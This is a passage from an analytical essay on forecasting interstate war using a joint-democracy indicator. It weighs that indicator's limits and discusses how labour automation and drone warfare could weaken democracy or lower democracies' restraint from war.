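In this method, regime type is still one of several reasons to raise or lower the estimate for a particular pair. Forecasters could use the evidence on joint democracy where it applies, and alliances, borders and deterrence elsewhere. The total would also be harder to manipulate than the simple measures Shulman worried about, because a sham election in a small country would hardly affect it.

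One problem with this method is that the pairs of countries aren't independent. A war over Taiwan could bring in Japan, North Korea or Russia, and counting each pair separately would count the same war several times. It is therefore better to list the ways a war could start than every pair that might end up in it. The list can also go out of date. In 1898 a British forecaster would have put France near the top, but in 1914 Britain and France fought on the same side.

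The biggest problem is that someone has to estimate the numbers. The first column is fairly easy to check, at least for India and Pakistan, which clash often. The second column, the chance that a clash becomes a large-scale war, is mostly judgment and has a large effect on the total. Raising that chance from 20 to 40 percent for a Chinese–American clash increases the total by more than a third. A count of democracies avoids such judgments, but only because it leaves out most of what people disagree about.

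### Will the old pattern last?

Any forecast from past data assumes that the same causes will keep working. For this indicator, that assumption could fail if democracy becomes harder to sustain or if democracies stop behaving as they used to.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews explanations for the rise of democracy and asks what automation would do to each. One of them is that rulers shared power because they needed ordinary people. They needed large armies, and found it easier to raise them from citizens with political rights, which may be why many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. They also needed taxes to pay for those wars, and industry needed educated workers.

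If machines could do most of the work and much of the fighting, rulers would need the public less. AI could also make repression easier and help autocrats process information, which has been one of their weaknesses. von Knebel considers the automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats to democracy, and military automation a lesser one.

The argument is plausible but speculative. Historians disagree about why democracy spread, and it may persist for reasons other than those that led countries to adopt it. Elections, courts and parties might survive long after the army stops needing conscripts. But if automation did cause democracies to collapse, the indicator would fall, and this would be a valid warning of war if joint democracy keeps the peace.

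The harder case is when countries remain democracies but war becomes less of a burden on their citizens. Kant expected citizens to hesitate to go to war because they would have to fight in it and pay for it. Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig argued in 2012 that democracies find unmanned weapons especially attractive because their voters dislike casualties, and that these weapons could weaken the restraint this dislike produces. Jonathan Caverley argued in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that when a country fights with expensive equipment instead of conscripts, the average voter bears less of the burden and has less reason to object.

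There is some evidence for this. In survey experiments by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, Americans were more willing to support military action with drones than with ground troops. In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that the American air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" needing its approval, partly because American forces faced little danger. However, people remotely control the drones in these experiments, and the Libyan campaign also used crewed aircraft. It is still unclear whether weapons that choose their own targets would make it even easier politically to go to war.

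Reducing the burden of war on voters might not do much damage to the peace between democracies. In Tomz and Weeks's experiments, people were reluctant to attack a democracy because they found it less threatening and thought an attack would be wrong, and drones change neither. The effect would probably be greater on wars between democracies and autocracies, where restraint depends more on that burden. If these mixed pairs went to war three times as often as pairs of autocracies, instead of 1.5 times, the expected rate of war would rise by about 74 percent even if the share of democracies stayed at today's level.
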